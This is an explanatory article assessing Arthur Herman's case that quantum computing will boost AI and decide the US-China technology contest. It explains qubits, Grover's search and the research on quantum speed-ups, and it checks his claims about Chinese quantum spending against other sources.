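# Arthur Herman on the convergence of artificial intelligence and quantum computing

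## Who is Arthur Herman, and what does a quantum computer do?

Arthur Herman (born 1956) is an American historian and policy writer. From 2018 he directed the Quantum Alliance Initiative, a programme on quantum policy at the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation that promotes American leadership. Quantum computers calculate using the physics of very small things, such as single atoms and particles of light. Herman calls the joining of quantum computing and artificial intelligence "convergence". He argues that quantum computers will make artificial intelligence far more productive, and that the United States must stay ahead of China in both technologies.

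Herman came to the subject from history. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at Johns Hopkins University on the political thought of French Protestants in the early seventeenth century, then made his name with popular books. *How the Scots Invented the Modern World* (2001) was a bestseller, and *Gandhi and Churchill* (2008) was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. *Freedom's Forge* (2012), about how American companies armed the Allies in the Second World War, led him towards quantum computing. Herman told NanoBCA (2019), a nanotechnology trade association, that the book was a hit in the Defense Department and that he began working with the department on how to return to the wartime way of doing things. That led to a post at Hudson, where he has been a fellow since 2014, according to his biography at the consultancy American Global Strategies. He worked first on energy and then on cyber security.

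Around 2016 Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, visited Hudson and mentioned that a quantum computer might one day break the encryption most networks rely on. Herman told NanoBCA that he immediately thought of *Sneakers*, a film about a black box that can decrypt anything. The security threat drew him to the subject, and he soon took up AI as well. Hudson Institute's page *Arthur Herman* lists an April 2019 event on what AI and quantum technology meant for national security.

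### The Quantum Alliance Initiative and its members

Herman held his first quantum conference in October 2017, and Hudson dates the Initiative to the following year. He gave NanoBCA two reasons for it. First, he had found that the people building quantum computers, mostly physicists, and the people designing new encryption, often mathematicians, ignored and sometimes distrusted each other. Second, he thought the United States could not win a "quantum race" alone and needed allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia.

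Companies took part in the Initiative early on. In January 2019 the Hudson Institute (2019) announced that 18 companies, universities and other bodies from eight countries had drafted technical standards under it. The drafts covered quantum random number generators and quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys as quantum signals so that eavesdropping leaves traces. Some of the companies, including ID Quantique, sold such equipment. The Initiative submitted the drafts to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms standards.

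Herman's report *Advancing the Quantum Advantage* (2022) contains the fullest list of backers, in which Hudson named 14 "past and present supporters" of the Initiative. They include the Canadian quantum computer maker D-Wave Systems, the telecoms companies SK Telecom and Rivada Networks, Toshiba's American arm, and several sellers of protection against quantum attack, such as QuSecure and Quantum Xchange. Hudson gave no amounts and did not say whether support meant a grant, a membership fee or something else. The report is favourable to D-Wave. Herman describes a comparison by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in which D-Wave's machine did better than IBM's on realistic problems, and D-Wave carries the report on its website.

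Many of the members also had a commercial interest in the Initiative's warnings. Quantum Xchange, for example, sells quantum-safe encryption, so it gains customers when leaders take the quantum threat seriously. When it joined, it described the group's mission as including the protection of American business and government from quantum attack by 2025, and its chief executive complained that leaders "don't fully recognize the urgency of the quantum threat" (Quantum Xchange, 2021). This commercial interest doesn't make the warnings wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who don't share it. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also urged an early start on new encryption, in a passage that Herman quoted to NanoBCA.

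Herman himself disclosed one tie, to the Maryland quantum computer company IonQ. In 2022 Scorpion Capital, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, accused IonQ of running on hype. Herman defended the company in a Forbes column against quantum sceptics, *Waging War on Quantum*, where he noted that IonQ's co-founder, whom he did not name, sat on the Initiative's advisory board. IonQ does not appear among the 14 supporters, though its chief scientist, Christopher Monroe, had spoken at the 2017 conference, Hudson Institute's *The Coming Quantum Revolution*.

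### In government and after Hudson

Herman also worked in government, as senior adviser to Robert O'Brien, President Trump's National Security Advisor. Govini's speaker biography, *Dr. Arthur Herman*, gives the dates as 2020-21. According to American Global Strategies, he has been asked for advice on three pieces of quantum legislation: the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which set up a federal research programme; a 2022 law on preparing government computers for quantum attack; and a later bill on quantum technology in defence.

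He has since left Hudson, though neither he nor the institute seems to have announced when. He probably left between April 2025, when the institute still listed him as a senior fellow and director of the Initiative, and February 2026, by which time it listed him as a former senior fellow on its page *Quantum Alliance Initiative*. He is now a senior research fellow at the Civitas Institute of the University of Texas at Austin. The publisher of his latest book, *Founder's Fire*, also describes him as founder and chief executive of Freedom's Forge Solutions, a technology consultancy.

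His most recent article on both AI and quantum technology appears to be *The US Has a Game Changer in the Struggle for High-Tech Supremacy*, which he wrote in early 2025 with the Republican congressman Michael McCaul. He seems to have turned to other subjects since then. *Founder's Fire* (2026) is a history of American founders from George Washington to Elon Musk, and the recent pieces on Civitas Institute's page *Arthur Herman* are about Trump, Musk and the lessons of wartime production. He therefore made his case for convergence during his Hudson years, before much of the recent progress in AI.

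### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits. Engineers can make a qubit from a charged atom (as IonQ does), a particle of light, or a superconducting circuit, and the mathematics is the same in each case.

Two numbers, called amplitudes, describe the state of a qubit. One belongs to 0 and the other to 1. Anyone who measures the qubit gets a plain 0 or 1, and the chance of each result is the square of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, the measurement gives 0 with a chance of 36% and 1 with a chance of 64%. It also wipes out the original amplitudes, so measuring again only repeats the first result. Physicists say that a qubit is in superposition when neither amplitude is zero. (In full generality amplitudes are complex numbers, and the chance is the square of their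 size. Ordinary positive and negative numbers are enough here.)

With several qubits, each amplitude belongs to a whole string of bits. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each additional qubit doubles the number, so *n* qubits have 2ⁿ. The qubits are entangled if no set of separate descriptions, one for each qubit, can reproduce the amplitudes of the whole.

This doubling is behind the figures Herman likes to use. In *Advancing the Quantum Advantage* he writes that ten entangled qubits can do a thousand calculations at once and 30 can do a billion, and he compares this to reading every book in the Library of Congress simultaneously. The numbers are right as counts of amplitudes, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. But the comparison leaves out measurement. Someone who read every book at once but could report only one line, picked at random, would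 be no better off than someone who had pulled one book off the shelf.

### Interference, with three qubits

To get a useful result, a programmer has to use interference to make the right answer likely before measuring. Because amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, a quantum operation can make them add up for some strings and cancel for others.

Three qubits have eight amplitudes, one for each string from 000 to 111, but a measurement returns just one three-bit string. Suppose that only one string, 101, solves some problem. The programmer does not know which string it is, but can build a circuit that checks whether a string is right, much as anyone can try a combination on a lock. The method below is the search algorithm that the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996.

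At the start all eight amplitudes are equal, at 1/√8, or about 0.354. Measuring now would give 101 one time in eight, which is no better than guessing. Each round of the algorithm then has two steps:

1. The checking circuit flips the sign of the amplitude for the correct string. The amplitude of 101 becomes −0.354 and the other seven stay at 0.354. The odds have not changed yet, since squaring removes the sign.
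2. A second operation replaces every amplitude *a* with 2*m* − *a*, where *m* is the average of all eight. The average is now 0.265. So the amplitude of 101 rises to 0.530 + 0.354 = 0.884, while each of the others falls to 0.530 − 0.354 = 0.177 (after rounding).

The square of 0.884 is 0.78, so a measurement after one round gives the right answer 78% of the time. Further rounds change the odds again:

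| Rounds | Amplitude of 101 | Amplitude of each other string | Chance of reading 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33.0% |

Two rounds use the checking circuit twice and nearly always succeed. An ordinary computer that tried two strings would find the right one only a quarter of the time. A third round makes success less likely because the amplitudes overshoot, so the programmer has to know how many rounds to run.

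The gain comes from the arrangement of the steps, and researchers have found good arrangements for only some kinds of problem. Herman allows for this when he writes that computing power grows exponentially "for a certain class of problems". The opening chapter of a book on AI and quantum computing, O'Reilly's *Quantum Inflection Points*, makes the point more bluntly: it would be senseless to run PowerPoint on a quantum computer. (Alexander Butler, the associate director of Herman's Initiative, contributed *Quantum Tuesday* to the same book.)

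### Physical and logical qubits

The arithmetic above assumes perfect qubits, but stray heat, vibration or radiation disturbs the amplitudes of real ones. Herman told NanoBCA that after any contact with matter, "boom! They are gone." Engineers call this damage noise. It happens before anyone measures the qubits, and engineers can reduce it. Noise is different from the natural randomness of quantum particles, which Herman gives as its source in an essay that compares AI to a hedgehog and quantum computing to a fox. Even a noiseless machine would give random results when measured.

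They can also correct it. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown qubit, so engineers spread the state of one qubit across many entangled ones. They then repeatedly check whether certain groups of these qubits still agree, without measuring the stored state, and any disagreements show where an error has occurred. The individual error-prone devices are called physical qubits, and the reliable unit they store together is called a logical qubit. One logical qubit may need dozens or thousands of physical qubits, depending on the hardware and the method. A machine that corrects errors fast enough to run long calculations is called fault-tolerant.

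This is why headlines about qubit numbers can mislead. Herman reports that D-Wave's Advantage has more than 5,000 qubits, and that Google's Sycamore, which the company claimed had outperformed supercomputers, had 53. Both figures count physical qubits, and the machines also work differently. D-Wave's uses quantum annealing, in which the qubits settle into a low-energy state that represents a good solution to a problem. Unlike Sycamore, it does not run step-by-step programs like the search above.

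### Machine learning, generative AI and RSA

Most AI today is based on machine learning, in which programmers fit a model to examples instead of writing out its rules. The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Herman's hedgehog essay reasonably describes machine learning as building statistical models that find regularities in large sets of data.

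Generative AI is a branch of machine learning whose models produce new text, images, code or designs. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do this by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. A bank's fraud detector, by contrast, scores payments. Both kinds of model are trained in much the same way, but in *The Great Covergence* (sic) Herman expects quantum computing to do little for generative AI and a great deal for AI in industry.

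Quantum computers might also change encryption. The usual example is RSA, a widely used system in which the key for locking a message can be public. That key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the system is secure because the primes are hard to recover. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would recover them quickly, by using interference to bring out a repeating pattern in arithmetic with the product. Security analysts use the term "cryptographically relevant quantum computer" for a machine big and reliable enough to do this to real keys. As a defence, they recommend post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that Shor's method does not solve.

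Herman misstates this in the hedgehog essay, where he writes of machines that could "factorize the large prime numbers" behind public encryption systems, "from RSA to AES". Primes cannot be broken into smaller factors, so an attacker has to factor their product. AES is also not a public encryption system. Its users share a single secret key, it involves no secret primes, and Shor's algorithm does not break it.

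## How does Herman link quantum computing, AI and the contest with China?

Herman set out the idea of convergence in *The Great Covergence*, a guest post dated 22 March 2024 on the trade news site The Quantum Insider. He begins with two possible futures for AI. In one, AI remains a source of entertainment and a tool for office workers, and governments regulate it constantly because people fear it. In the other, it starts a revival of American manufacturing. Herman writes that how AI joins up with quantum technology "will probably determine the difference".

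He names four tasks in which quantum computing would help:

- **Combinatorial optimisation** means choosing the best of a huge number of combinations, such as which lorry should carry which load by which route.
- **Molecular simulation** means calculating how the atoms and electrons in a molecule behave. Herman says quantum computers are already showing skill at this.
- **Matrix diagonalisation** is a way of simplifying a large grid of numbers. Analysts use it to reduce a mass of data to a few main patterns.
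- **Pattern matching** means finding where a known pattern recurs in data.

Herman then lists many benefits, some of which follow fairly directly from these tasks. Better optimisation would help a company run its supply chain or a utility decide which power stations to use, and better simulation would help drug researchers. Other benefits are harder to connect to the four tasks. Herman expects AI and quantum computing together to let industrial robots handle toxic materials without "spilling a drop". Such a robot needs good sensors, fine control and quick reactions, and he doesn't say which of these a quantum computer would improve. He also expects military drones to pinpoint a series of targets. But Herman wrote in *Winning the Race in Quantum Computing* (2018) that quantum computers will be "complex installations" with elaborate cooling. A drone could not carry one, so the quantum computer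 would have to do its calculations beforehand or send results over a radio link.

Herman concedes that quantum computing's role in generative AI will be "fairly marginal". This excludes ChatGPT and the other large language models, which most of his readers in 2024 would have had in mind when they thought of AI. The boundary is also awkward, because a model that proposes new drug molecules is generative AI too, yet he counts drug research among the main beneficiaries.

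Herman names no quantum algorithm for any of the four tasks, and he doesn't say how much faster or more accurate a quantum computer would be, how large it would need to be, or when anyone might build it. He also doesn't mention China. His companion essay on the hedgehog and the fox reuses much of the same text and adds that AI can help engineers deal with the noise in quantum computers, but it doesn't mention China either. He argues for government investment and for beating China in other texts.

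### A Manhattan Project for quantum computing

In an October 2017 Wall Street Journal article, *The Computer That Could Rule the World*, Herman called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb in wartime, to build the first fully operational quantum computer. He suggested calling it the National Quantum Initiative, and it would combine government money, private industry and the national laboratories. He did not mention AI, and his main reason for the project was that a hostile country with a quantum computer could in theory read everyone's encrypted secrets.

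Herman had in mind far less money than the original Manhattan Project, which he said cost about $30 billion in today's money. He cited a request from the National Photonics Initiative, an alliance of optics companies and scientific societies, for an extra $500 million for quantum research over five years. That would add $100 million a year to the $200 million he said the government was already spending.

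In *Winning the Race in Quantum Computing*, an essay for the journal American Affairs, Herman puts the argument in historical terms. He writes that Britain was once supreme because it had the biggest navy and the most colonies, and that the United States later came out on top through industry and advanced weapons. In this century, he writes, supremacy will go to the nation that controls "the future of information technology, which is quantum". His argument depends heavily on quantum being the future of information technology, but he gives little support for that claim. He also says most experts agree that quantum computers will never completely displace ordinary ones. If they are right, a country could lead in quantum computing without controlling the rest of information technology.

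The essay also contains his most detailed proposals. He wanted a national strategy with priorities, timetables and a budget, overseen by a National Quantum Security Council. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the deputy head of the military's Cyber Command would lead the council. He also proposed a formal alliance, because he thought American cooperation with countries such as Canada and Australia rarely went beyond universities. The essay mentions AI only briefly, as another field in which China was investing heavily.

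### A parallel argument about AI

Herman developed his argument about AI and China alongside his argument about quantum computing. In April 2019 he spoke on a Hudson Institute panel about both technologies, *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Technology*. The other speakers included Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, and Paul Stimers, who ran the Quantum Industry Coalition, an industry group. In its announcement, Hudson presented AI and quantum computing as two fields in which Russia and China were investing, and asked how Washington should keep its military superiority. It did not mention the idea that one technology would improve the other.

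Herman is often more concerned with how China organises AI research than with the research itself. In an interview with the broadcaster NTD, he described civil-military fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. He said whatever Chinese companies achieve in AI belongs to the state "lock, stock, and barrel" if the military needs it. American officials have to persuade companies to help, and he cited Google as one that had refused. He expected China to end up with smarter weapons and said a lead in AI would help it develop other technologies.

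Herman made this argument most fully in a 2024 Commentary essay, which the Hudson Institute republished. He dates China's determination to lead in AI to May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game go. Less than two months later, Beijing published a plan to become the world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Herman describes the state's use of face recognition against the Uighurs in Xinjiang and the army's interest in drone swarms and faster decisions. He concludes that the United States needs a strategy for "advancing American AI supremacy".

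That essay mentions quantum technology only in passing. Herman cites a forecast of rapid growth in Chinese spending on generative AI as one sign of danger, but he expects quantum computing to help generative AI less than any other branch of AI. By his account, then, a quantum programme would do little to counter that part of the threat.

### Where Herman joins the three subjects

Herman links AI, quantum computing and the contest with China in *The Quantum Revolution Is Now*, a Korea Herald column apparently from early 2024. He predicts that quantum computers will make the analysis behind drug design and climate models more precise, and that AI will reduce noise in quantum computers and help engineers design better ones. He then says the only question is whether China or the United States and its allies will dominate the new age.

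Herman doesn't explain how convergence would decide that question. Quantum computers would have to improve AI enough to matter to a whole economy or army, and the country that built them would have to keep most of the benefit. He takes the improvement for granted and does not discuss who would get the benefit. Keeping it at home could be difficult, because companies already offer quantum computers over the internet, as Herman noted of IBM in 2018. The Wire China (2025) reports that the Chinese company Origin Quantum has said people in 139 countries have used its 72-qubit machine. A government could cut off foreign users, and Herman favours export controls, but in these texts he does not connect them with the gains he expects for AI.

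By December 2024, Herman was again arguing mainly from code-breaking. In *Who Will Be Trump's Quantum Czar?*, he urged President-elect Trump to appoint a "quantum czar" and called a computer that could break today's encryption "the decisive weapon of the 21st century". He wanted the czar to come from the quantum business and to work with AI and semiconductor companies "to drive all three technologies to the next level". He also wanted the czar to promote quantum key distribution, which some companies in his Initiative sold. Code-breaking is his main reason for public investment in both 2017 and 2024, while convergence adds a promise of economic growth.

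The staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, have since made the connection more explicit in *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025). They write that nations combining quantum technology with AI-driven research "will compound their advantages exponentially", but they do not measure the compounding, so this remains a forecast. They also expect the first country to deploy quantum technology at scale to keep its lead, because its rivals would have to solve many new problems and not just refine known designs.

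The Commission's staff also disagree with Herman about which country's system is better placed. He treats civil-military fusion as a Chinese strength, while they suggest that central direction may make it harder for China to combine different technologies. Recent events give their view some support. Damien Bérubé reports in *Taking a Look at China's Quantum Ecosystem* (2026) that Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI, left quantum computing research in 2023 and 2024 and gave their equipment to state-backed laboratories. In his Korea Herald column, Herman still named Alibaba as a company Beijing was mobilising for its quantum effort.

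### Is China really outspending the United States?

Herman's case for public money also depends on the claim that China spends far more. He has given different figures in the 2017 article, the American Affairs essay, the Korea Herald column and a Forbes column, Herman's *Can the US Halt China’s Quantum Quest?* (2022):

| Year | China | United States | Ratio Herman states | Ratio from his numbers |
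|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $10 billion over 2½ years | $200 million a year | None | 20 |
| 2018 | $11.4 billion over 2½ years | $200 million a year | More than 30 | 23 |
| 2022 | More than $12 billion | None given | None | None |
| 2024 | $15.3 billion | $3.7 billion | Almost 5 | 4 |

The 2018 ratio is wrong even if the figures are accurate. Spread over two and a half years, $11.4 billion is about $4.6 billion a year, or 23 times $200 million. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets one laboratory's budget against all federal spending on quantum research.

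The budget of the new national quantum laboratory in Hefei is doubtful. English-language writers, including Lin and Singer in *China is opening a new quantum research supercenter*, repeated a figure of about $10 billion, but the provincial government put the first phase of construction at less than $1 billion, The Wire China reports. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, could not find the larger figure in Chinese-language media and suspected a translation error. Chinese groups large numbers in ten-thousands instead of thousands, so a translator can easily be off by a factor of ten. The first phase cost about 7 billion yuan, according to PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Ambition*, and ten times that would be roughly $10 billion.

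Another possible explanation comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which has described $1 billion for the laboratory and a separate $10 billion for projects such as a quantum satellite and the Beijing–Shanghai communications network. Either way, Herman's figure is not a reliable estimate of the laboratory's budget. If he had used $1 billion over the same period, his ratio would have been two. Nobody outside China knows the laboratory's later running costs, so the true total may be higher.

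The $15.3 billion that Herman used in 2024 comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which described it as announced government investment. The consultant Marin Ivezic points out in PostQuantum's *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify* that McKinsey has never explained how it reached the figure. Bérubé traces a similar figure, $15 billion, to one press report, which cited unnamed insiders as saying that a planned centre would cost 100 billion yuan. State media also reported that investment would reach 100 billion yuan by 2022 but gave no details, according to Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post.

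Lu Chao-Yang, a leading Chinese quantum physicist, told Foreign Policy in 2023 that the real amount was perhaps a quarter of $15 billion. That would be just under $4 billion, about what Herman gives for the United States. Lu may not know about all the military and provincial money. He also has an interest in larger budgets, and complained in 2021 that Chinese researchers were "still waiting for the real money".

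Bérubé's team works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that campaigns for American technological leadership and so has little reason to play down Chinese spending. With the data company Datenna, the team instead examined Chinese purchases of cryostats, the refrigerators that keep many quantum devices close to absolute zero. From the number of cryostats and the budget of a typical laboratory, they estimated that the Chinese state paid for at least $150 million to $350 million of university quantum research in 2024. This is a minimum because purchasing records omit secret projects. The American figure was about $400 million. They concluded that total public funding in the two countries was broadly comparable, while American private investors spent 14 times as much as Chinese ones.

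ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024) reports an even wider private gap in an earlier count of start-up funding. American quantum start-ups had $1.28 billion in capital, 29 times the $44 million that Chinese ones had. That is almost the reverse of Herman's claim about public money.

Chinese public spending may now be rising. In December 2025 China launched three regional venture funds totaling about $17.5 billion, according to CSIS's *Understanding China’s Quest for Quantum Advancement*. But the funds cover several industries, and China has not disclosed how much will go to quantum technology.

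Even an accurate total would be a poor guide to which country is ahead in convergence. China's best-known quantum projects are in communications, where it leads the world. Its satellite and fibre networks distribute encryption keys, which does not speed up AI. Convergence requires quantum computers, and Herman accepted in his 2022 column that the United States was ahead in those.

### What Washington has done

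American policy has moved in the direction Herman wanted, but that does not show that he caused the change. His 2017 article noted that Congress had already held hearings on a national quantum programme. *Quantum Computing*, from his own institution, the Hudson Institute, described a dialogue with lawmakers about the security risks. This is evidence that he took part in the debate, but not that he changed its outcome.

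The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 authorised up to $1.2 billion over five years, more than twice the sum Herman had cited, and set up a coordination office in the White House. In *What's Next For Quantum In 2021*, he praised the Act as one of the Trump administration's major achievements. By late 2024 he was complaining that parts of it had expired and that Congress had been slow to renew it.

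The government also adopted export controls of the kind Herman supported. In 2022 he argued for targeted restrictions on quantum chips and sensors alongside more research funding. RAND researchers advised against controls that year because they thought controls would impede useful international research. In May 2024 the Commerce Department added 22 Chinese quantum organisations to its restricted list. China has meanwhile become much less dependent on foreign equipment. It imported about 90% of its cryostats before 2020, Bérubé reports, but by 2025 Chinese manufacturers made nearly 90% of sales of ultra-low-temperature equipment. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, so it is hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

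The closest official counterpart to Herman's idea of convergence is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025. It combines AI, quantum information science and supercomputing to speed up American research, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Genesis Mission and Quantum Technologies* (2025). But AI has the leading role, and the White House has since described the mission as using AI to accelerate discoveries in several fields, "including quantum". Herman's convergence essay was mainly about how quantum computing could help AI.

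On 21 May 2026 the administration announced that it would invest $2.013 billion in seven quantum computing companies and two quantum foundries, four times the amount in Herman's 2017 article. In its post *Welcome to the Quantum Moment*, the Foundation for American Innovation said the decision validated a case that its writers had been making since October 2025. One of those writers had disclosed a position at a fund that invests in quantum companies.

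In June 2026 Trump signed an order on quantum innovation that covers several of Herman's requests. It provides for an updated national strategy, partnerships with industry, secure supply chains and work with allies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ushers in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. However, Trump put his existing science adviser in charge of coordination rather than a quantum entrepreneur. The order also starts a national effort to build a powerful quantum computer. The White House lists scientific discovery and commercial use as the aims of this effort, but not better AI or code-breaking.

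## Would quantum computers speed up AI?

Herman assumes that quantum computers would improve AI, but how much they would help depends on the task. In 2018 he wrote that a quantum computer could "look at every potential solution simultaneously" and, in less than a second, produce the best answer and nearly ten thousand close alternatives. This is misleading, because a measurement returns only one string of bits. For a search with no clues about which candidate is right, the best possible quantum algorithm is Grover's, which needs about √N steps to search N candidates. That is far fewer steps than checking the candidates one by one, but far more than looking at them all at once would take.

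### Optimisation and search

A delivery company could use Grover's algorithm to plan its routes. It would build a circuit that checks whether a plan costs less than some target. The algorithm would then find such a plan among a million in roughly a thousand steps, which is a quadratic speed-up.

Whether it saves any time depends on how long each step takes. Quantum steps are slow because the computer has to run a whole checking circuit while correcting errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a quantum computer takes a millisecond per step, while a large bank of ordinary chips together completes a step every tenth of a picosecond (10⁻¹³ seconds). To search N candidates, the quantum computer then needs √N × 10⁻³ seconds and the chips need N × 10⁻¹³ seconds. The two times are equal at 10²⁰ candidates, when both searches take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

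| Candidates | Quantum computer | Ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 10¹⁶ | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁰ | 116 days | 116 days |
| 10²⁴ | 32 years | 3,200 years |

On these figures, the quantum computer is faster only on problems that take it months or years. Using ten times as many chips would raise the break-even point to 10²² candidates, a search that would take the quantum computer more than three years. Extra quantum computers help less, since a hundred of them sharing a Grover search finish only ten times faster.

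Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) made a more careful estimate in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*. All three did the work at Microsoft, which develops quantum computers. They compared one present-day chip with an imagined quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits, and asked what it would take for the quantum computer to overtake the chip within about two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, each check could take no more than a fifth of a 16-bit multiplication, which is impossible. A cubic speed-up would allow about 45,800 such operations per check, and a quartic one 2.8 million. They concluded that useful applications need at least a cubic or quartic speed-up. Their list of likely dead ends includes current quantum methods for weather simulation, where Herman had promised enormous improvements, and many quantum methods for training machine learning models.

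In 2018, as evidence that quantum computers could speed up optimisation, Herman cited a D-Wave machine that did certain computations a hundred million times faster than an ordinary chip. The figure came from a 2015 Google experiment, which used problems designed to suit the machine and compared the machine with one ordinary method running on a single processor core. Google's researchers noted that other ordinary methods could solve most of these problems about as quickly as the D-Wave machine. According to *Quantum Decoding Algorithms* (2026), quantum annealing, the method D-Wave's machine uses, has still not shown a broad advantage on practical problems.

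A newer algorithm has a better claim to a large speed-up. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for problems with more constraints than anyone can easily satisfy. It uses interference to favour solutions that satisfy many of the constraints. To set up the interference, the computer has to solve a decoding problem, similar to removing errors from a garbled message, so the algorithm works well only where the decoding is easy.

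Their best example is finding a polynomial that passes through as many sets of allowed values as possible. With ten times as many constraints as variables, they calculated that a quantum computer would satisfy about 72% of the constraints. The best fast ordinary algorithm they knew satisfies 55%, and guessing satisfies 50%. But this problem comes from coding theory and cryptography, and it has an algebraic structure that delivery routes lack. On a less structured problem with 50,000 constraints, the quantum algorithm would satisfy about 83%, but an ordinary program the team wrote specially for it reached 88% in seven minutes.

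In *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders*, Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) studied large random problems in which each constraint involves only a few variables. They work at the bank JPMorganChase, which would benefit from better optimisation. They proved a limit on the performance of decoders that use only nearby parts of the problem. They expect no exponential speed-up from these decoders, though this conclusion rests partly on a conjecture. In their simulations, a standard non-quantum method beat the limit every time. An efficient decoder that uses the whole problem might still give an advantage, but nobody has found one in the range where it would be needed.

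*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging estimate for random logic puzzles in which every clause has eight variables. A quantum computer would overtake a good ordinary solver after about 15 hours, but it would need roughly 74 million physical qubits.

### Matrix problems and the cost of loading data

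Herman also expects quantum computers to help with matrix diagonalisation. Large grids of numbers are central to machine learning, and the best-known quantum algorithm for them solves systems of linear equations. Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published it in 2009. It starts with a grid A and a list b, and finds a list x such that Ax = b:

1. The computer stores the entries of b as amplitudes. Thirty qubits can hold about a billion entries this way.
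2. It splits this state into components that A merely stretches or shrinks, and records the factor for each. This is the quantum counterpart of diagonalising A.
3. It divides each component by its factor, which undoes the effect of A.
4. The amplitudes are now proportional to the entries of x.

The quantum algorithm is exponentially faster than a good ordinary method. For a system with N unknowns, the ordinary method takes time roughly proportional to N, while the quantum algorithm's time grows with the logarithm of N. For a billion unknowns, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 30.

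In his 2015 article *Read the Fine Print*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave four conditions for this speed-up. The computer must be able to load b quickly. The grid A must be simple to apply, for example because most of its entries are zero. It must also not magnify small errors too much. And the user must want only a summary of x, such as an average, because reading out a billion entries takes at least a billion measurements. Researchers have since improved the algorithm, and some newer versions can handle grids that magnify errors more. But Kammerlander and colleagues still list fast loading and limited output among the requirements.

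Loading data is a particular problem for AI, which learns from huge amounts of it. Hoefler and colleagues estimated that even their optimistic quantum computer could take in only one gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 for an ordinary chip. At those rates, the quantum computer would need more than two hours to load a terabyte, while the chip would need less than a second. Measurement also destroys the stored state, so the quantum computer generally has to load the data again for each run. Hoefler's team concluded that quantum computers suit problems with little data and a lot of calculation.

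Even when loading is easy, the quantum advantage can disappear. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. It used a huge table of other people's choices to predict what a customer would like, and it was exponentially faster than any known ordinary algorithm. Two years later Ewin Tang, then an 18-year-old student working with Aaronson, found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential gap. The quantum algorithm assumed the table was stored in a way that made loading fast. Tang showed that an ordinary computer could use similar storage to pick out a small sample of the most informative rows and columns, which was enough to make good recommendations.

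In a 2021 paper in Physical Review Letters, Tang extended the idea to principal component analysis, which diagonalises a matrix to find the main patterns in data. This is very close to what Herman describes. Tang showed that the exponential speed-up for this task also depends on assuming that the data is already stored in a convenient form. Quantum computers may do better on patterns that involve three or more variables at once. Kammerlander and colleagues report a quartic speed-up for some of these problems, but they exclude the standard matrix version because ordinary computers already solve it efficiently.

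Kammerlander and colleagues also doubt Herman's prediction of a revolution in the power grid. They discuss a quantum algorithm that could simulate an electrical grid, but say it would be much faster than an ordinary computer only for grids with more than about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) elements, which is more than any real grid is likely to have.

### Pattern matching and machine learning

In computer science, pattern matching usually means finding where a short pattern occurs in a longer body of data. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, list quantum algorithms for this with a speed-up far greater than quadratic, but they say it is unclear whether the problem occurs naturally. Herman may mean something broader, such as learning to sort examples into categories like healthy and diseased cells. Researchers have tried this with small quantum circuits, often training the circuit's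 settings much as they would train the numbers in a neural network.

The results have mostly been disappointing. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) of Xanadu, a Canadian quantum computing company, built 160 small datasets for *Better than classical?* and tested 12 popular quantum models on them, though not every model on every dataset. They simulated circuits of at most 18 qubits on ordinary computers. Standard machine learning models did better overall. Removing entanglement from a quantum model often left it just as accurate, which suggests that its quantum features contributed little.

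Earlier papers had made quantum models look better. Bowles and colleagues found 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used the word "outperform". About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten an ordinary one, and only three reported that it had not. Selective publication can produce this pattern without dishonesty. In a simulation, the team gave quantum models an average score of 0.55 and ordinary ones 0.65. When 100 simulated researchers each tried 20 quantum models and published only the best, the average published quantum score was 0.74.

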